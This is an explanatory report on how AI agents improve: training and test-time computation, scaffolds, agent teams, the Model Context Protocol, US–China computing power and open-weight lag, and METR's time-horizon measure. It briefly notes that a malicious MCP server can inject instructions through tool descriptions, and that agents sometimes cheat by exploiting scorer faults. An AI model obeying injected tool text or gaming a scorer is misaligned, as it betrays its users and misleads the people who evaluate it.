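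The best measure of what this training adds comes from comparing models with the same level of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, and o3's is barely lower at 0.902. They score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 and score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. With no improvement in pretraining, o1 scored over 15 points higher than GPT-4o, about one and a half times the gain from the large pretraining run behind GPT-4.5. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. But o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, so part of their gain comes from that extra computation.

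### More computation while answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it acts. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it works from, so it can try an approach, detect a contradiction and switch to another. A developer can also run several attempts and keep the best, if there is a way to identify it. Neither method improves the model's loss, but OpenAI describes the rise in ability from written reasoning as drastic.

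In charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024, using 100 times as much computation to answer raised the score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, from about 20% to about 80%. The score rose only half as steeply with extra reinforcement learning, so the same improvement through training would have taken 10,000 times as much computation. Training is paid for once, but longer answers add to the cost every time somebody uses the model.

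How an agent uses the extra computation also matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 software tasks. With the scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant, runs that tested after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. The link may not be causal, since a model may test more when its repair is already going well, but it fits the earlier calculation on the value of catching errors.

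### Scaffolds and tool connections

Connecting a model to more tools expands what it can do. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a shared standard released in November 2024, lets a developer write one connection to a database or calendar and use it with many agents. But more tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a case at the web company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

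Researchers separate the scaffold's effect from the model's by holding one fixed and changing the other. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results from both kinds of comparison for Claude models on software repair.

| Held fixed | Changed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scaffold, from SWE-agent to PatchPilot | 33.6% → 53.6% |
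| Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 | Scaffold, from SWE-agent with extra tools to OpenHands | 73.2% → 77.6% |
| SWE-agent with extra tools | Model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 49.0% → 73.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Model, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 52.8% → 76.8% |

A new generation of model added about 24 points, while a better scaffold added 20 points for the older model but only about 4 for the newer ones. Many developers conclude that scaffold gains fade as models improve. Part of the decline is a ceiling effect, because a score of 73% leaves less room to rise. But the pattern remains when gains are measured in odds, which corrects for this effect. The best scaffold multiplied the older model's odds of success by about 2.3 and the newer models' by about 1.3. Mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, scored within a point of the much more elaborate OpenHands.

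Other coding results agree. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that Claude Code and Codex did not give Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 longer time horizons than its own simple scaffolds did. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which runs succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. Scaffolds made more difference to token use. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that token use varied by up to 40 times, while success rates stayed within 8 points of each other.

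The evidence that the effect of scaffolds isn't fading comes mostly from scaffolds that suit the task badly. For example, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent but 34% in a generalist scaffold, and that GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues explain that models in the generalist scaffold must write Python code for every action, even a web search. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* also reports a 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 between Claude Code and another scaffold.

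*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five scaffolds on small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters and found mixed evidence on whether scaffolds matter less as models grow. The leading scaffold's margin over its rivals shrank as model size increased, but the spread among all five did not narrow.

Scaffolds also change which tasks a model solves. In *ReCreate* (2026), the best of five scaffolds solved 147 software problems with a given model. The five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Some of the extra 37 are probably luck, since running the best scaffold five times would also have solved more problems than running it once. Small samples can also exaggerate differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a difference of 27 percentage points for GPT-4o between scaffolds in a simulated shop, but each test had only 15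 tasks, so the difference amounts to four tasks.

The claim is therefore about half right. On software repair, a specialised scaffold now raises success rates only a little over a good plain one, and most of the improvement comes from the model. But a scaffold that suits a strong model poorly can still waste half of its ability, and a good scaffold can help a weak model a lot. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI-written scaffolds often lifted the small GPT-5.4-mini above the full GPT-5.4 on questions about what characters in a story know and believe. Scaffolds also matter more at the edge of what agents can do, where nobody has yet worked out a good plain one.

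### Teams of agents

In the usual team, a lead agent divides a job among helpers, each with its own context window, and combines their results. Anthropic's first product of this kind, a research assistant, beat a single agent by over 90% in the company's own tests, according to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, a German account from 2025. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The developers thought the design less suited to work where each step depends on the last, as in much programming. Teams can save money by giving routine work to a cheaper model. In Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 directing the cheaper Sonnet 5 reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance on a web research test at 46% of the cost.

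The largest demonstrations involve Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer could check, written in the proof language Lean. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, using about six billion tokens, with occasional instructions from one researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The work succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform that stored every statement still to be proved and its links to the others, so any agent could see what was ready to work on.

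Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents repeated the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher steering (Martin et al., 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led the other 999. They had ordinary programming tools and a shared database, and a Lean checker tested everything they submitted.

A Russian report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes the run in more detail. In the first ten minutes, the lead agent set up five database tables for plans, tasks, notes and finished work. It then assigned each of the 60 statements on Anthropic's list to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After 27 minutes the team had proved three, so the lead shelved 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten. About 750 helpers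 eventually worked on the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which they split into 2,418 smaller tasks. An agent had earlier put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The team proved it in hour 28.4, and Lean accepted the whole proof 18 minutes later.

The second run used a thousand agents instead of dozens and was about nine times faster, but only part of the speed-up came from working more quickly. It used a third of the tokens, at about three times the rate. The rest of the speed-up came from having less to write, and the finished proof was a seventh as long. The agents also started with 47 proved results from September, a list of milestones and a newer model. Each of these probably helped, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

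Proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is close to ideal for a team of agents because the work divides into thousands of parts and Lean immediately checks each one, so one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a less tidy job, in which more than 1,000 agents took eight days to build a prototype operating system with drivers, windows and an installer. A working prototype is a looser standard than a checked proof, but it suggests that teams can handle some work whose parts have to fit together.

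### Must growth slow once reinforcement learning takes a large share?

One argument implies that recent growth was a temporary burst. When laboratories began serious reinforcement learning around 2024, it used a tiny share of the computation in a training run. Suppose a run used 99 units for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 roughly doubles the total, from 100 units to 199. Multiplying it by 100 again raises the total to about 10,100, roughly 50 times as much. Scores rise roughly with the logarithm of computation, so each hundredfold step should bring a similar gain, but the second has to wait for new data centres.

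The timing of the speed-up fits the argument, since growth accelerated in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared and before AI models were good enough to help researchers much. In early 2026, the time horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, and some forecasters who accepted the argument expected the doubling time to return to about seven months by the end of the year.

The 2026 data on capabilities show no slowdown. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz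 quotes this estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The baseline is the period when reinforcement learning was supposed to be giving a one-time boost. METR attributes most of the change to AI's own work on research, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the published version.

The arithmetic about reinforcement learning could still be right, because gains from pretraining sped up at the same time. Pretraining had contributed little at OpenAI since GPT-4, but it began to contribute a lot in 2026. METR's analysis of OpenAI's curve, reported by 凤凰网, found that the loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while the capability index had not accelerated nearly as much. Slower gains from reinforcement learning would produce that pattern, but so would an unstable relation between loss and capability, which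 METR's figures also suggest.

Some of the pretraining gain may be a one-off. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model costs about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggests that it is about five times larger. A jump in size brings later progress forward, and a company can't repeat it every few months. But Anthropic's loss kept falling after Mythos, from 0.250 in April to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The forecasters wrongly treated reinforcement learning as the only source of progress that could speed up. Judging whether reinforcement learning's contribution has slowed requires knowing how much computation each model used for it, and neither company's loss curve includes that.

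## Who does the work, and where?

Several firms usually share the work behind a finished agent. For example, HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, sells agents that no single firm fully controls. Customers set them up by filling in templates. According to Staufer and colleagues, the agents run only on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI rents its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Many companies make agent products, but few make the models inside them. One online directory lists more than 600 such products, while about a dozen American and Chinese companies produce nearly all the leading models.

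| Layer | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (part of SpaceX), Amazon | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax | |
| Training environments | The model makers themselves, Mechanize, Prime Intellect, Surge, Mercor | The model makers, which also buy from outside | |
| Scaffolds and protocols | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Model Context Protocol | Agent TARS (ByteDance), Mobile-Agent (Alibaba) | n8n (Germany) |
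| Finished products | Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Perplexity and the model makers | Kimi (Moonshot), AutoGLM (Z.ai), MiniMax Agent | SAP (Germany), Opera (Norway), Manus |

Training environments get the least publicity of the four layers but now account for much of the spending. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and should take 55% by late 2026. Pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7% over the same period, though pretraining may still have grown in absolute terms because the total grew so quickly. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, adds that China's industry for such training data is at a very early stage.

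Scaffolds are often free. OpenAI and Google publish the code for Codex and Gemini CLI, and academics released SWE-agent for free. A company that sells access to a model loses little by doing this, since users still pay for tokens.

### The Model Context Protocol

An office agent has to reach calendars, files and databases. If ten agents each need to use twenty services, programmers must write 200 connections. With a shared standard, each agent and each service needs one adapter, or 30 in all. Most of the industry has settled on Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) as that standard.

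The owner of a service, such as a customer database, writes a small program called an MCP server. When an agent starts, its scaffold queries the server and gets a list of tools with each one's name, plain-language description and required inputs. One tool might find a customer by email address. The scaffold passes the list to the model, and if the model requests that tool, the server searches the database and returns the result. The model can therefore use a tool that didn't exist when its developer trained it.

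The lists take up space in the context window. The model also reads tool descriptions and results in the same stream as the user's request, so a malicious server can insert its own instructions.

OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025. That December, Anthropic gave it to a new foundation that the two companies had set up with the payments firm Block under the Linux Foundation. By then, 20 of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index supported it, including 12 of the 13 business platforms, according to the AI Agent Index website. Only six, all business platforms, supported Agent2Agent, a protocol Google started for passing work between agents.

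### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

To build the index, Staufer and colleagues searched with the research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, checked the results against other lists and consulted two experts on Chinese products, which produced 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to meet the criteria for agency and be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skills. It also needed at least one sign of importance: 10,000 estimated searches, 20,000 GitHub stars, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer in one of several groups of leading AI companies. Thirty products qualified, and the researchers recorded 45 facts about each from public documents.

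Companies incorporated in the United States made 21 of the 30 agents, and Chinese companies made five. The other four came from SAP and n8n in Germany, Opera in Norway, and Manus, whose parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. Incorporation is a rough guide to where people work. Manus's founders, for example, started the company in China.

Nearly all the products run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The main exceptions are products from Chinese developers, which use their own models. Nine products let the customer choose between model suppliers, which offers some protection if one raises its prices or has an outage. Twenty-three of the 30 products are fully closed, and the makers of the other seven publish their scaffold code.

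Autonomy varies with the type of product. The 12 chat assistants mostly work at L1 to L3, taking a set of actions and then waiting for the user's next message. The five browser agents work at L4 or L5, and some give the user no way to step in before they finish. On the 13 business platforms, an employee builds the agent at L1 or L2, but it may then run at L3 to L5, starting by itself whenever a customer record changes. Staufer and colleagues based these levels on documentation and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behave.

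Developers disclose far less about safety than about features. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each product and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five products had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Of the 13 agents that operated at the highest levels of autonomy, only four came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself, not just its model. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, while Manus and Moonshot's Kimi agent each had information in one. Z.ai was the only Chinese developer with a published safety framework. An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers asked every company for corrections, but only four sent substantive comments.

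The AI Agent Index covered 67 agents in its 2024 edition and only 30 in its 2025 edition because its selection criteria changed, not because the field shrank. Most of the 67 specialised in software engineering or computer use, according to the earlier index's *Further Details* page. The 2025 edition excluded specialists, including coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot, and its importance criteria also removed many small and academic projects. Releases were speeding up. About half of the 67 had appeared in the second half of 2024, and 24 of the later 30 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

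### Money, computing power and staff

The index counts HubSpot and OpenAI as one developer each, so it doesn't show how unequal they are. Epoch AI put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

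Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, spend heavily on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The cloud companies that build the data centres spend more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will make $764 billion in capital spending in 2026, compared with about $102 billion by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

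Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
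| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the evidence behind these figures varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's, so its true figure may be lower, although it also uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google.

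OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of these chips. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from SpaceX, so it depends on competitors. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than half of the 13 million that Nvidia alone had sold by the end of 2025. The leading laboratories could therefore keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips.

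All of China may have only a few times as much computing power as OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, one based on counting chips and the other on how much computing power Chinese models need. Both are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the figure at 4.6 million, including rented foreign capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

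Chinese laboratories are also much smaller. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries, which makes their money go further. Fortune (2026) reports that China trains one and a half to two times as many AI-relevant PhDs as the United States. But Chinese researchers who move abroad tend to stay. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at an American institution in 2025.

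### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei is building one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In a study published in November 2026, Epoch AI's analysts used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on each building. They calculated how much heat the equipment could remove, and used that to work out the site's electrical power and likely number of chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators.

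Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger data centre has 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts, at a cost of $6.4 billion. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts and cost $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). China can supply plenty of electricity, but its chips use it inefficiently, so Horinger gets only about 40% as much computing power from each megawatt as Colossus 2. Each H100-equivalent at Horinger also cost about two and a half times as much.

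Horinger is smaller than another Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may use. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts that site at 123,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million by early 2027. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at its own site, to answer users' requests rather than train models. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. A shortage of advanced memory chips is holding Huawei back.

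### How far behind are open-weight models?

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Analysts usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by the time since a closed model first reached the score that the best open model has just matched.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate, which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its broad capability index between January and May 2026. Mozilla fitted METR's time-horizon data and got 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

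Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on harder tests. In October Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of about four months on short hacking tasks but about seven in simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. The institute treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it ran few such scenarios. That figure matters more for agents, though, because it suggests that open models fall further behind as tasks get longer.

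The scores developers report can also overstate how good their models are. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran private tests and placed it near GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The centre may have had political reasons to stress an American lead, and it reports that the gap is widening, while an independent index shows it holding steady.

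Few people can run the strongest open models on their own hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. Most users therefore rent the model from a hosting company, much as they would rent a closed one.

### Why coding came first

Agent developers have put more effort into programming than into any other kind of work. Automatic tests made it well suited to reinforcement learning, and it also brings in revenue. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, credit coding and other agent tasks with lifting Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. AI developers also write software themselves, so they can find an agent's faults without waiting for customer reports. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every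 month.

Other fields offer some clues about which reason matters most. Formal mathematics has perfect automatic checks but few paying customers, and it has produced impressive results but hardly any commercial products. Business administration has plenty of customers but no agreed test of success. Eleven of the 30 agents in the 2025 index are marketed for automating office work such as sales, support and human resources, but only nine of the 30 have published capability scores, and those scores are for coding or for operating a computer. Automatic checks may explain where models improved fastest, while customer demand may explain where companies built products. Coding had both, and developers also wanted the tools for themselves.

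Tasks whose results can't be checked quickly, such as negotiation, strategy and managing long projects, get less attention. Personal errands have also received less attention than office work, and only seven of the 30 products emphasise tasks such as filling in forms, ordering and booking. Few developers have worked on how agents should identify themselves to websites, and ChatGPT agent was the only product that signed its requests so that a site could verify where they came from. The index left out agents built for a single field, so it doesn't measure how much effort goes into specialised fields such as law or medicine.

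### Universities, volunteers and governments

Google Scholar has more than twice as many papers from 2025 that mention "AI agent" or "agentic AI" as from 2020 to 2024 combined, according to Staufer and colleagues. The count includes any paper that uses either phrase, so it overstates the growth in research on building agents. Heffernan reports that China leads the world in AI publications and citations and holds around 74% of granted AI patents.

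None of the 30 agents came from a university, but academics built many of the tests that companies compete on, including SWE-bench and OSWorld. A test costs far less to build than a leading model and can influence how others spend a great deal of money. Academics also collect information that companies don't volunteer, as in the index.

Volunteers and small firms contribute mainly to scaffolds and tool connections. They depend on large companies for open-weight models, and those companies share only part of what went into the models. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires for a model to count as open source.

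Governments mostly pay for contests, testing and buildings. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the clearest case of public money producing working agents. The American and British testing centres evaluate other people's models. Horinger is part of East Data West Computing, a Chinese state programme that moves data centres to the country's energy-rich west.

### Is the centre moving?

The evidence for a shift towards China and open models comes mostly from use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the coding ranking on Arena, a widely watched comparison site. The American coding company Cursor built its own model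 on a Chinese open-weight one. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag in cybersecurity had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

Mozilla calculates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. At those rates, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in under a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the result depends on its slow figure for closed ones. Other analysts found a doubling time of about three and a half months for closed models in early 2026, and at that rate they would be pulling away.

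Epoch AI's broader measure does not show open-weight models catching up. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. A constant lag also matters more as progress speeds up. A model four months ahead can finish tasks about one and a half times as long if the time horizon doubles every seven months, and more than twice as long if it doubles every three and a half months.

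Revenue has shifted to open models less than usage has. The Linux Foundation found that closed models accounted for 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The strongest Chinese models came out after that period, but cheap models can handle most of the traffic and still earn little.

Qian argues that Americans often mistake China's ambitions and resources for achievements, citing as an example its abundant electricity, which can't make up for missing chips. Qian wants to show that fear of China shouldn't stop the United States from slowing AI development, and so has a reason to play down Chinese strength. The figures on computing power, revenue and staff still support the essay's main point that American firms lead at the frontier.

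That lead is smaller than expected from the difference in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training, which by itself should put American models about 13 months ahead. The institute puts the actual lead at about 6.5 months and attributes most of the gap between the two figures to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's embassy has called accusations of improper distillation entirely unfounded. If the institute is right, Chinese laboratories can stay close behind the leading models with less computing power but will find it hard to pass them, because distillation needs a stronger model to copy. The lag would then depend partly on how well American companies prevent others from copying their models' outputs.

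## How fast is the length of task agents can finish growing?

How much a four-month lead is worth depends on how fast agents improve. The usual measure is growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. For the best public models, it was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, and METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time range from about three to seven months, depending on the tasks and years they cover.

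### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They first collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program could score. The shortest, such as picking out the file of commands from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster without changing what it does.

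Next they timed people on the tasks. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, taking 2,529 hours in total. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length.

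Each agent then attempted every task about eight times. For tasks with a graded score instead of a pass or fail, the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. METR now runs each task six times, and its staff check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scorer.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is one half. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the *h* and *b* that best fit the agent's record of successes and failures.

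The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only on some attempts. Someone who picks one such task and gives it to GPT-5 five times therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of five successes, far above the 3% for five different tasks.

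### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, set *p* to 0.8. Then 1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b* = 1.25, so (*t*/*h*)^*b* = 1/4, and

*t* = *h* × 4^(−1/*b*).

An agent with a long 50% horizon can still fail often on short tasks. If its 50% horizon is 10 hours and *b* is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 1 hour, because 4^(−1/0.6) is about 0.1. The curve is so shallow that the agent would also complete 20-hour tasks about 40% of the time and 100-hour tasks about 20% of the time.

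The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes, which implies a *b* of just under 0.6. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so their *b* was between about 0.8 and 1.

These gaps are wider than compounding errors alone would produce. If an agent made errors at a constant rate and never repaired them, its success rate would fall as 0.5^(*t*/*h*) and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The gaps are probably wider because tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty, so an agent fails some short ones and completes some long ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits both kinds of curve to results on a collection of mathematical programming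 puzzles. The two curves rank the models in nearly the same order and give similar horizons. Both summarise the results well enough, but they don't explain how an agent fails.

### The trend since 2019

In the original study, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

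Kwa and colleagues are surer of the growth rate than of any single model's horizon. Every model attempts the same tasks, so if the sample contains unusually easy ones, all the horizons come out too long by a similar factor and the growth rate barely changes. METR found that an exponential fits the 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off is harder to rule out, because its early part looks exponential, but METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing.

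In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It has 228 tasks in all, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (95% range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
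| Version 1.0, 170 tasks | From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | From 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | Public models, on longer tasks | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Much of the difference between versions 1.0 and 1.1 came from the change in tasks, since most of the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its move to new testing software made a relatively small difference. The 89-day figure is the least reliable in the table because it covers the shortest period and the fewest models.

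The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In version 1.1, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes (roughly 3 to 12 hours). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used.

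The November update therefore needed new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them as far longer than the originals, by METR's estimate, and some as more open-ended. The 27-hour result is for tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a useful new evaluation.

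A rough check on the update is to compare its endpoint of 27 hours with an early measurement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour in version 1.1. Growth from 1 hour to 27 is about 4.8 doublings over 21 months, or about one every four and a half months. The gap between that and 3.6 months could mean that growth sped up, or that the new tasks are harder for agents than old tasks of the same length.

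Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports another estimate, of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's own capability index instead of METR's tasks, but his estimate is not independent evidence because the conversion from index points to hours relies on METR's earlier results.

### Do other fields show the same growth?

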